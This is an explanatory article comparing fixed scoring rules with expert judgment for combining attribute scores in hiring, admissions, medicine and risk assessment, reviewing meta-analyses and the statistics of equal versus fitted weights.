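# Combining attribute scores: when a fixed rule matches or beats expert judgment

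## What is the difference between combining scores by rule and combining them by judgment?

Employers, universities, hospitals and parole boards often score a person on several attributes and then combine the scores into one verdict. They can combine them by judgment, weighing the scores against each other in their heads, or by rule, using a formula chosen beforehand. Researchers, most of them psychologists, have compared the two methods since the 1920s under the name "clinical versus statistical prediction". Despite the word "clinical", the comparisons cover college grades and bankruptcies as well as patients.

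Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, work through the case of an employer with a middle-management post to fill. The employer has four scores for each candidate, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of their invented candidates look like this:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 4 | 3.5 |
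| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 5 | 2 |
| Biodata (facts of the person's background) | 3 | 3.5 |
| Structured interview | 3 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **15** | **13** |
| Interviewer's overall impression | 3 | 3.5 |

Candidate 1 leads by two points on the sum, but candidate 2 leads by half a point on the impression, so the employer can accept all four scores for both people and still not know whom to hire.

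### The terms

Each of the four numbers is an *attribute score*, a rating or measurement of one aspect of a case. An attribute score can be a human judgment, as the interview score is here. The *outcome* is the later result the verdict should predict, here how well the person does the job. Research papers often call it the criterion. The impression in the bottom row is an *overall rating*, a single intuitive score for the whole case.

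A *fixed rule* is a formula that somebody sets before seeing the case and applies identically to every case. The usual form is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here the x's are the attribute scores and the w's are the weights. With *equal weights* every w is 1, which gives the 15 and 13 above. Meijer and colleagues also try weights an expert might pick, counting the ability test and the interview double. Candidate 1 then gets 4×2 + 5 + 3 + 3×2 = 22 and candidate 2 gets 20.5, so candidate 1 still leads, although two of the lower-ranking people in their pool of five swap ranks.

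Equal weights make sense only once the scores share a scale. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, has a pair of graduate-school applicants who show why. One has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test, and a grade average of 3.3; the other has 680 and 3.7. Viable applicants ran from about 500 to 800 on the test and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. Anyone who adds the raw numbers gets 753.3 against 683.7, and the grades have counted for practically nothing. If each score is instead its position within its range, from 0 to 1, the first applicant has 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second has 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. The order flips. (Statisticians more often standardise, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, but the purpose is the same.)

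In *human aggregation*, a person combines the scores into one verdict in their head. This includes more than gut feeling. Meijer and colleagues point out that a verdict with a long and sensible explanation still counts as holistic if no rule produced it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, also include case conferences, where several professionals discuss a patient.

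Their category of mechanical prediction is just as broad. It includes regression equations, actuarial tables, computer programs, plain sums, and even an arbitrary cutoff on a single score. A rule counts as fixed if everyone who applies it to the same data gets exactly the same answer, even if the rule is complicated or bad. Hospitals have long used a very simple one, the Apgar score, which gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, respiration, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

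Different people can judge the same case differently, and so can one person on different occasions. This unwanted variation is called *noise*. Harvard Law School's summary of *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives the example of a doctor who decides one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. A fixed rule removes noise only from the last step, when the scores are combined. If one interviewer would give candidate 2 a 4 and a colleague would give a 3, the sum still changes by a point depending on who conducts the interview. This is why Meijer and colleagues average the ratings when several people interview the same candidate.

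### Who collects the scores and who combines them

Collecting information and combining it are separate steps, and a fixed rule governs only the second. As Meijer and colleagues put it, "the combination rule is mechanical, not the information collection." People who dislike fixed rules often confuse the two steps and suppose that a rule excludes the expert or accepts only test results.

The psychologist Jack Sawyer built a classification on this distinction in 1966. He asked of every prediction method how the information came in and, separately, how it became a verdict. That gives eight methods:

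| Information | Combined in the head | Combined by rule |
|---|---|---|
| From human judgment (interviews, observation) | Pure clinical | Trait rating |
| From measurement (tests, records) | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| From both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |
| From both, plus a verdict that the other method of combining has already produced | Clinical synthesis | Mechanical synthesis |

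People tend to forget the trait-rating cell, in which an expert supplies every score and a formula combines them. *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) studied this arrangement using impressions from a structured interview. A much older example is a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff rated its 30 items from the patient's history and examination. Some items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman even set the weights by judgment, based on what earlier studies had found. The scale was still a fixed rule, because nobody had any discretion once the items were rated.

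The bottom row of the table covers two compromises that use both a person's judgment and a formula. In mechanical synthesis, the overall rating enters the formula as one more score, and the employer must follow the total. Adding the impressions of 3 and 3.5 to the sums above gives 18 for candidate 1 and 16.5 for candidate 2. In clinical synthesis, which Meijer and colleagues call holistic synthesis, the employer sees the rule's total and may change it, say by adding two points for a useful skill that nobody had assessed.

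In 1954, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, described a case that shows how much the combining step alone can matter. Pollock reproduces it in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Three skilled readers of case records rated several fairly complex factors from a client's initial interview, and the researchers combined the ratings into a crude index. On 47 new cases, the index correlated .52 with the client's later progress. The readers also predicted progress directly from the same interviews, but those predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. Because the index used only the readers' ratings, those ratings contained useful information, which the readers lost when they did the combining themselves.

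This is one small, extreme study, but Dawes reaches the same conclusion from the wider literature, that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Someone who knows the field has to decide what to look for, such as letters of recommendation, and whether a high score on a given scale is a good or bad sign, because a formula cannot determine either.

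### Meehl's question

Meehl set out the field's question in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and Grove and Meehl later restated it. How should one combine facts about an individual, such as life history, interview ratings and test scores, to make a prediction about that individual? Meehl collected the 16 to 20 comparisons that existed at the time, and in all but one of them the statistical method did about as well as the clinician or better.

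Grove and Meehl argue that professionals making decisions about individuals have to choose between the rule and their judgment when the two disagree. If an employer has one post, and candidate 1 has the higher total score but candidate 2 makes the better impression, the employer can't follow both methods. Grove and Meehl accept the common reply that sensible professionals use both methods when it is applied to research, where ideas can come from a conversation with a patient as easily as from a table of correlations.

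Meehl's question is empirical, and a badly designed comparison can give the wrong answer. Grove and Meehl therefore set conditions for the studies they would count, the first being that the person and the rule must predict for the same cases. The earliest comparison they know of, a 1928 study of Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, did not ensure this. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the nature of the crime and the prisoner's age, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They did much worse than the count at predicting failure, but when two of them predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the count. However, the psychiatrists, unlike the count, could call a case doubtful, so their percentages leave out an unknown number of prisoners, presumably the ones who were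 hard to predict.

The person and the rule must also work from the same information, except that the rule may have less, as it did in most studies. When Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation for predicting first-year grades, the equation used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had those two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview with the student. Such a study is biased in the person's favour. If the counsellors fail to beat the equation, a shortage of information can't be the reason. If they do beat it, the result is ambiguous, because they may have combined the facts better or may have had more of them. Grove and Meehl found no study that gave the rule more information than the person.

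Both methods must also be tested against the same measurable outcome, and ideally the people whose forecasts are being tested should not help judge it. Wittman's electroshock study does not meet the last condition. The psychiatric staff forecast each patient's response at a conference before treatment, and a staff meeting judged the response afterwards. Grove and Meehl suspect that the forecasts influenced the later assessments, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

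Some comparisons unfairly favor the formula. A formula fits the cases used to set its weights too well, because the weights also reflect chance patterns in those cases, so it should be tested on new ones. The index in Meehl's example correlated .62 with progress in the group used to build it, but only .52 in the 47 new cases. Meehl conceded that some of his studies lacked this check. He also called the clinician in this literature "a shadowy figure", because few studies reported results for each clinician separately. It would be useful to know whether some clinicians reliably beat the formula, but picking out the best performer afterwards does not establish this, because in any group of roughly equal guessers, one will have had the most luck.

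### From a correlation to a pair of cases

Most of these comparisons report their results as *validity*, the correlation between a verdict or score and the outcome. A correlation, r, is 0 when the two have no straight-line relation and 1 when they fall exactly on a rising straight line. Values in between mean little to most readers. *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) converts r into the probability that, of two cases picked at random, the one with the higher rating turns out better. People find this form easier to understand, according to work cited by Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019).

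P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula holds when ratings and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The higher-rated case does better exactly when the difference between the two cases' ratings has the same sign as the difference between their outcomes. These two differences are also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. After standardising them, we can draw them as the positions of a single random point along two axes that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The signs disagree when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each θ wide, which together take up a share θ/π of the circle. The signs therefore agree with probability 1 − θ/π, which equals the expression above.

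| Validity (r) | Chance that the higher-rated case turns out better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| .10 | 53% |
| .28 | 59% |
| .44 | 65% |
| .60 | 70% |
| .80 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

An employer who moves from a validity of .28 to one of .44 therefore ranks five or six more pairs correctly in every hundred. The more traditional measure, the share of variance explained, is the square of the correlation. It rises from 8 to 19 per cent, which sounds like a much larger improvement. Both measures are correct, but the pairwise one makes the failures easier to see. At .44, the higher-rated person still turns out worse about one time in three.

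The percentages are averages over random pairs. If two candidates have nearly equal ratings, the chance of ordering them correctly is close to 50% at any validity below 1. The chance is much higher for a pair from opposite ends of the scale. Employers seldom choose between random pairs, because by the final round the weak candidates are gone and the remaining ratings are close together. The chance of ordering two finalists correctly is therefore usually lower than the percentage in the table. The formula also does not fit outcomes with only two values, such as whether a parolee reoffends. For those, researchers usually report the percentage of correct predictions.

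## How much better do fixed rules predict than people?

The largest pool of comparisons is in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis (statistical summary) of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which people and a rule predicted the same thing. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

Few of the individual studies are close to that average. Grove and Meehl had described the same 136 studies in 1996. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the rule and the people were about equally accurate in another 64, and the people were clearly more accurate in 8. Grove and colleagues put the share of studies in which the rule was clearly more accurate at between 33 and 47 per cent, depending on how the data are analysed, and the count of 64 gives the top of that range. A hospital that replaces a professional's judgment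 with a formula can therefore expect no visible change about half the time, and it will seldom lose accuracy.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners. They searched 56 years of research and found 67 studies with 92 comparisons. Again, the statistical method was somewhat more accurate. Its advantage was 13% in the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards. The gap varied with what people were predicting, where the data came from, what kind of formula the researchers used, and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

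The 10% and 13% figures agree, but the two reviews cover the same decades and must share many studies, so they are not independent evidence. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (Kreiter and colleagues, 2018) argues for formulas in medical school admissions, citing meta-analyses of "over 150 studies". Grove's 136 studies and the 17 in the meta-analysis described next add up to 153, so this is probably the same evidence again.

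### Jobs and degrees

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compares how well rules and people predict outcomes for employees and students. It includes a study only if people and a rule combined the same information, as nearly as possible, to predict the same outcome, and it excludes any rule that used facts the people could not see. The search ran to 2008 and found 17 eligible studies with 25 samples. The rules made predictions for 2,263 workers and 889 students, and the people made predictions for 2,027 workers and 632 students. The people were experts who knew the job and the organisation. Many of them worked in assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates do a series of exercises and often use interviews and tests as well.

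| Outcome | Samples | Validity of rule | Validity of people | Pairs in the right order, rule | Pairs in the right order, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .28 | 65% | 59% |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | 64% | 62% |
| Training results | 2 | .31 | .16 | 60% | 55% |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic results | 3 | .47 | .46 | 66% | 65% |

The last two columns convert the correlations with Dunlap's formula. "Other academic results" covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive examinations and completion of the degree.

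For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues report an improvement in prediction of "more than 50%". This figure compares the two correlations: .44 is 57 per cent larger than .28. It does not mean that an employer makes 50 per cent more good hires. Suppose that half of all applicants would do the job well, the employer takes the top 30 per cent, and scores and performance follow a two-dimensional bell curve. About 71 of every hundred people hired will then do well if the correlation is .44, compared with about 63 if it is .28 and 50 if the employer chooses at random.

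Even the .44 looks too high. Kuncel and colleagues list the validity and size of every sample, so anyone can recalculate their averages. Weighting the nine job-performance samples by size, as they did, gives an average of .38 for the rule before any correction, but the paper reports .47 at that stage and .44 after a first correction. The same method reproduces the paper's other nine uncorrected averages, including the .28 for people, so the weighting can't be the cause of the discrepancy. Either the list or the average must contain an error. At .38, the rule's correlation is about a third larger than the people's, and the employer in the example gets 68 good hires in a hundred.

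All the figures may also be too low. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of job performance, and employers usually have ratings only for the applicants they hired, who differ from each other less than the whole pool did. Both facts shrink correlations. If the outcome measure has a reliability of .60, for example, true correlations of .32 and .39 will appear as .25 and .30, and the gap between them shrinks from .07 to .05. Kuncel and colleagues did not have the data to correct for this.

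### Rules that only add

The rules in this collection range from plain sums to regression equations with many terms. In eight of the 25 comparisons, the rule only summed or averaged the scores with equal weights, so these eight are the most direct evidence on simple rules. Borman (1982) studied military recruiters in training, and Feltham (1988) studied candidates at an assessment centre. Kuncel analysed 270 people for a master's thesis in 1999. The other three samples are unpublished, and the meta-analysis cites them as personal communications from 1998.

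| Sample | Outcome | People assessed | Validity of equal-weight rule | Validity of assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borman | Training | 47 | .39 | .30 |
| Feltham | Training | 141 | .28 | .11 |
| Feltham | Job performance | 141 | .28 | .16 |
| Kuncel's thesis | Job performance | 270 | .31 | .20 |
| Kuncel's thesis | Advancement | 270 | .37 | .23 |
| Unpublished, first | Job performance | 233 by rule, 112 by assessors | .35 | .26 |
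| Unpublished, second | Job performance | 163 by rule, 48 by assessors | .31 | .24 |
| Unpublished, third | Job performance | 120 | .38 | .30 |

The equal-weight rule beat the assessors in all eight comparisons. The unweighted averages are .33 for the rule and .23 for the assessors, so the rule puts about 61 of every 100 pairs in the right order and the assessors about 57. The gain is modest, but the rule is simple enough for anyone to work out by hand.

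These numbers need no correction for fitted weights, because the sums didn't use any. A sum can still look better than it is if a researcher first checks which attributes predict the outcome and then adds up only those. Kuncel and colleagues excluded results they knew were produced this way.

The tally of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size. The eight results are not fully independent, since Feltham's and Kuncel's candidates each seem to appear twice. In two of the unpublished samples, the rule covered many more people than the assessors did.

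Still, the rule predicts better in every comparison, even though the assessors in Feltham's study had more information. To predict job performance, the rule added up scores from the exercises, while the assessors also had the results of an ability test. To predict training results, the rule used only the mark from one group exercise and the candidates' nominations of each other. The assessors had both of those as well as the other exercises and the ability test, and their predictions of training results had a validity of .11.

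### How fair were the comparisons?

In most of the other samples, researchers fitted the weights by regression to the same people whose outcomes they were predicting. This overstates the rule's accuracy, especially when there are few people and many attributes. With 35 people and six attributes unrelated to the outcome, a regression will still account for 6/34 of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about .42. One of the job-performance samples, from a 1974 dissertation by Huck, consists of 35 Black women. The regression there reached a correlation of .78, compared with .35 for the assessors.

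Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They first estimated ρ, the correlation that the best possible weights would reach in the whole population, and the validities in the first table include this correction. They then estimated how well weights from one sample would predict for new people, using a formula by Browne:

ρc² = [(N − p − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²] / [(N − 2p − 2)ρ² + p]

Here N is the number of people and p is the number of attributes. If Huck's regression used six attributes, its correlation of .78 would fall to .73 at the first step and .68 at the second. Huck also had a sample of 91 white women, for whom the correlation of .62 would fall to .59 and then .56 with six attributes.

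The second step is the fairer one for an employer who fits a formula once and then uses it. It lowers the rule's validity for job performance to .40 and for grades to .56. Validity for training results stays at .31, because both of those samples used equal weights. The rule no longer leads on advancement, where both methods score .36, or on other academic results, where both score .46.

The tie on advancement combines two opposite results. For the 270 people in Kuncel's thesis, a plain average reached .37 and the assessors .23. Removing them from the overall figures leaves four samples with fitted weights, in which the rule would reach only about .35 with new people, while the assessors reached about .44. An employer with a hundred past cases and a long list of attributes could therefore do worse with a fitted formula than with its assessors, a risk that equal weights avoid.

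The tie on other academic results depends on one small study. Robertson and Hall (1964) predicted the success of 38 graduate students, and the faculty's ratings beat a weighted sum by .74 to .54. Without those students, the average for people falls from .46 to .38, and the average for the rule hardly changes. This doesn't justify excluding the study, but a tie means little when the average for people is based on only 161 students. The faculty's win is also ambiguous because they knew something about the students' achievements that the sum left out.

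In at least seven of the 25 comparisons, the people had facts that the rule did not use. Sarbin's counsellors, for example, reached .69 in one group of students and .35 in another, while the equation reached .70 and .45. Nystedt and Magnusson (1972) even told their judges how well each test predicted grades and how the tests correlated with each other, which is nearly everything needed to work out good weights. The judges reached .47 and the regression .73, though the regression's figure is certainly inflated because there were only 30 cases.

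One of the 25 comparisons is very weak because the rule's validity of .45 comes from a 2003 meta-analysis of assessment centres, while the assessors' .37 comes from a different meta-analysis published in 1987. Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge that the assessors may not have had the same information as the rule.

The evidence is also old. None of the academic samples is more recent than 1972, and none of the work samples is more recent than 1999, apart from that pair of meta-analyses. Interviewers who now rate each attribute on a structured form might combine the ratings better than a counsellor did in 1943, but this collection offers little evidence on whether they do.

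### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Rules look less impressive in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) compared doctors with formulas that estimate whether a patient has a condition such as a blood clot in the lung or a broken ankle. It covered 31 studies of 13 conditions and included only rules that were derived from a statistical analysis of earlier patients and then tested on new ones, so inflated weights are not a problem here.

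In each study, doctors and rules were compared on two measures: the share of patients they declared free of the disease, and how many of those patients had it after all. Clearing more patients saves tests and treatment. Of 41 direct comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgment, the rule missed fewer cases in 2, a similar share in 33 and more in 6. In both comparisons where it missed fewer, it also sent more healthy patients for tests. Among the 33 with similar misses, the rule cleared more patients than the doctors in 7, about as many in 16 and fewer in 10. No rule did better than the doctors on both measures.

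Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from where doctors and rules set the cutoff. Designers who are afraid of missing a clot will make a rule that clears a patient only when the score is very low, which misses few clots but leads to many scans. A doctor who accepts more risk will order fewer scans and miss more clots, even if the doctor and the rule rank the patients' risk identically. A correlation measures how well a method ranks cases, whatever the cutoff, so these results do not directly contradict the ones from hiring. They do show that better ranking is not enough in practice, since somebody still has to choose the cutoff.

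"Similar" here means that a statistical test found no significant difference, and a small study can easily fail to detect a real one.

The ankle studies show how the design of a test can change the result. In two of the three, the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, flagged more patients than the doctors did. But in one of those studies the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray, and in the other they knew they could order one whenever they liked. A doctor can safely say "no fracture" when an X-ray will catch the mistake. Sanders and colleagues contrast these two studies with a randomised trial in which the decision had consequences. Emergency doctors sent 99.6 per cent of patients for X-rays using their own judgment and 79 per cent using the rules.

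Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Two other flaws favour the rule. Researchers often applied it afterwards from the records, when they may have known the diagnosis, and in some studies its result influenced the diagnosis used as the right answer. Another flaw favours the doctors. Many of them recorded their findings on a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more accurate than usual.

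On this evidence, a hospital has no general reason to expect a diagnostic rule to detect more disease than its doctors do. But a formula often does as well as a doctor who has examined the patient, which fits the many ties that Grove and Meehl counted.

### Predicting new offences

Courts and clinics use risk assessment tools, which list risk factors and rules for scoring them, to judge whether someone will offend again. Psychologists have long believed that these tools beat unaided judgment. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found that the evidence for this belief was weak. Nine systematic reviews supported the tools, but none had directly compared them with unaided judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 per cent had serious flaws. In many of them, researchers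 had not recorded anyone's forecast and had instead treated an official decision, such as releasing a patient, as a prediction that the person was safe.

Members of the same group (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then collected studies that compared the tools directly with unaided judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* covers 31 studies with 169 results, based on 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent offences, sexual offences and offences of any kind significantly better than unaided judgment did. The difference held across populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for risk of bias.

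This evidence is newer and broader than the hiring studies, but it tests the combining step less exactly. A tool also specifies which facts to look for and how to rate them. Someone without a tool has to select, rate and combine the facts unaided, so part of the tools' advantage may come from how the facts are selected and rated.

Untrained people can sometimes match a tool. In Dressel and Farid (2018), people recruited online read descriptions of real defendants and made forecasts about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. However, the participants learned after each of their 50 forecasts whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a new study without this feedback, the tools were significantly more accurate than the participants. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues point out that practising clinicians rarely, if ever, get such feedback.

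## Do the weights have to be right?

In eight of Kuncel and colleagues' comparisons, the rule was a plain sum of scores, with no attempt to find good weights. The sum predicted better than the assessors in all eight. This is surprising because some attributes must predict the outcome better than others, and a plain sum gives them all the same weight.

Weights can come from several places. *Optimal weights* come from regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights whose resulting score correlates most highly with the outcome in a set of past cases. Experts can state weights outright, as when an employer counts the interview double. A researcher can also infer experts' weights by running a regression on their past verdicts, which produces a *model of the judge*. Weights can also be equal, which requires no data on outcomes, or random. Dawes calls a formula "proper" if its weights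 are optimal and "improper" otherwise. An improper formula still needs an expert to pick the attributes and decide whether each raises or lowers the score.

The crudest formula in Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper predicts a couple's happiness from how often they make love minus how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples in Missouri, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later study of 27 people in Oregon, the difference between the two counts correlated .40 with people's ratings of their own happiness, although neither count alone predicted those ratings significantly.

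### Ten thousand random formulas

A model of a judge's decisions usually predicts better than the judge does. In 1971 Dawes explained this by supposing that the model keeps the valid principles in the judge's decisions and drops the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) retracted this explanation, writing "I was wrong." He had never checked whether weights taken from an expert beat weights picked blindly, as they should if the judge's principles explained the model's advantage.

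Dawes asked a research assistant to try random weights. For each attribute, the assistant drew a number from a normal distribution, ignored its sign and used it as the weight. Only the direction of each attribute, whether it raised or lowered the score, was fixed in advance. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each set of data. Dawes told his audience that the results "surprised hell out of me".

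Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes reprinted it in 1979. The first set of data came from 861 psychiatric patients who had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Clinical psychologists used the scores to predict whether a patient's later diagnosis would be neurosis or psychosis. The second covered 90 psychology graduate students at Illinois, with ten attributes for each, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. The third covered 111 graduate students at Oregon, with a GRE score, college grades and the selectivity of the college for each. The last came from a laboratory experiment in which people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness, and learned the right answer after each guess.

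| Outcome | Judges | Validity of judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Optimal weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 29 clinical psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois grades | 80 Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades | 41 Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
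| Oregon faculty ratings | Admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | Participants | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The figures for judges, their models and random weights are averages. The random formulas beat the judges in four rows and tied with them in the fifth. They beat the models of the judges in three rows and lost to them in two, so the experts' weights seem to have contributed little beyond indicating whether each attribute should raise or lower the score. A random formula does have one advantage over a person because it applies the same weights to every case.

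Only 5 of the 29 clinicians and none of the 80 Illinois students did better than equal weights, so the averages were not hiding many excellent judges. None of the clinicians did better than the regression.

The table's five rows contain less evidence than they appear to. Two rows cover the same 90 students, and the admissions committee's .19 covers only 23 of the 111 students at Oregon, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The ellipse experiment could hardly have counted against equal weights, because its designers calculated the value as ij + jk + ik, which treats the three attributes i, j and k alike.

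Equal weights beat the average random formula in every row, and Dawes gives a proof that they must. Take M sets of standardised predictions, each with a positive correlation rᵢ with the outcome, and let r̄ be their average correlation with each other. The average of all the predictions correlates with the outcome at

Σrᵢ / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Since r̄ is at most 1, the square root is at most M, and the result is at least Σrᵢ/M, the average of the separate correlations. Averaging thousands of random formulas gives every attribute practically the same weight, so the equal-weight sum is in effect the average of those formulas and must predict at least as well as they do on average.

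### The algebra of a weighted sum

Suppose there are k standardised attributes and every pair of them has the same correlation, ρ. Their plain sum has a variance of k(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Now weight the attributes, and let W be the sum of the weights and S the sum of their squares. The weighted sum has a variance of (1 − ρ)S + ρW², and its covariance with the plain sum is W(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the sums:

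r = W·√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) / √((1 − ρ)S + ρW²)

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, W is 6 and S is 14. If ρ is .5, the numerator is 4.90 and the denominator is 5, so r is .98. Counting the first attribute three times as much as the last therefore ranks people in almost the same order as weighting all three equally.

| Weights | ρ = −.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = .3 | ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | .87 | .93 | .97 | .98 |
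| 2, 1, 1, 2 | .87 | .95 | .98 | .99 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | .55 | .76 | .89 | .93 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | .32 | .50 | .69 | .79 |

In the second row, an employer gives the ability test and the interview double weight. The last row puts all the weight on one attribute, which is the worst case as long as no weight is negative. Setting W and S to 1 in the formula gives r² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, the lower bound that Einhorn and Hogarth published in 1975.

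The validity of the plain sum equals the validity of the optimally weighted sum multiplied by r, because the part of the outcome that the optimal sum fails to predict is uncorrelated with every attribute. Suppose the optimal weights are 3, 2 and 1 and give a validity of .50. Equal weights then give .49 if ρ is .5, and .46 if the attributes are uncorrelated. By Dunlap's formula, the employer puts 67 of every 100 pairs in the right order with the optimal weights and 65 or 66 with equal weights.

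Even badly wrong weights leave much of the ranking intact. In an example from Dawes's talk, the best formula gives double weight to two of four uncorrelated attributes. If someone doubles the other two instead, the resulting scores still correlate .80 with those from the best formula.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains the pattern using a single attribute. The share of variance lost is the square of the error in the weight, so a weight of .8 where .9 would be best loses 1 per cent of the variance. Small errors therefore lose very little, which is why Dawes speaks of a "flat maximum".

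Wainer also tried to estimate the loss in general. He assumed k uncorrelated attributes whose best weights were equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75, and gave each a weight of .5. He put the expected loss at k/96 of the outcome's variance, but it should be k/48, because the integral in his proof leaves out the density of the distribution. With three attributes, equal weights would therefore lose about 6 per cent of the variance, rather than Wainer's 3. The theorem also can't cover many more than three attributes, because the squares of the best weights of uncorrelated attributes add up to the share of variance they explain, which can't exceed 1, and weights in Wainer's range have an average square of .27.

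Most people have taken a test scored this way. Wainer quotes Bert Green's remark that test makers had done this since the Army Alpha, an intelligence test from the First World War. They score every item in the positive direction, discard the poor items and add up the rest.

### Why fitted weights lose accuracy on new cases

The optimal weights discussed so far are the true ones, which nobody knows in practice. An employer has to estimate them from past cases, and fitted weights also reflect chance features of those cases. If three brilliant hires happened to have poor biodata scores, the weight for biodata will be too low. Wainer adds that a few extreme cases can change the weights a lot, and that similar cases may not appear in the next sample. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from past cases.

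The employer can estimate how many cases it needs with Browne's formula, which Kuncel and colleagues used to correct their fitted rules. For the same three attributes, with true weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a best possible validity of .50, weights fitted to 30 past cases reach a validity of about .45 on new ones. This rises to .485 with 100 past cases and .493 with 200. Fitted weights overtake equal weights at 38 cases (about 13 per attribute) if the attributes are uncorrelated, but at 146 cases (about 49 per attribute) if they correlate .5 with each other, because equal weights then lose so little validity.

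Dawes cites computer simulations for a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per attribute to beat equal weights. His own data roughly fit this rule. The Illinois study had nine students per attribute, and equal weights did better than fitted weights on new cases, .60 to .57. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per attribute, and fitted weights did better, .46 to .34. The Oregon researchers fitted weights to half of the students, about 18 per attribute, so the two methods should have performed about equally. Equal weights did better, .48 to .38, though luck probably explains part of that margin.

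Wainer disagreed with Einhorn and Hogarth about whether to use equal weights when the sample is large. According to Wainer, they stopped supporting equal weights once there was enough data to show that the true weights differ. He thought that even perfectly known weights would seldom be worth the effort of using them. The results for the psychiatric patients support Einhorn and Hogarth, because equal weights lost about a quarter of the validity even though there was enough data to estimate better ones.

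Newman (1977), an early critic of equal weights, generated artificial data from populations whose true weights he knew, fitted formulas to one sample and tested them on another. In *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, he reported that equal weights predicted better only under "a very restricted class of conditions": the true weights were all positive and fairly similar, and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Employers and admissions committees often meet the first two conditions, though, because they choose attributes that they expect to count in a candidate's favour. The sample can also be much larger than 50, as the 146 cases above show, if the attributes overlap and the true weights are not far apart.

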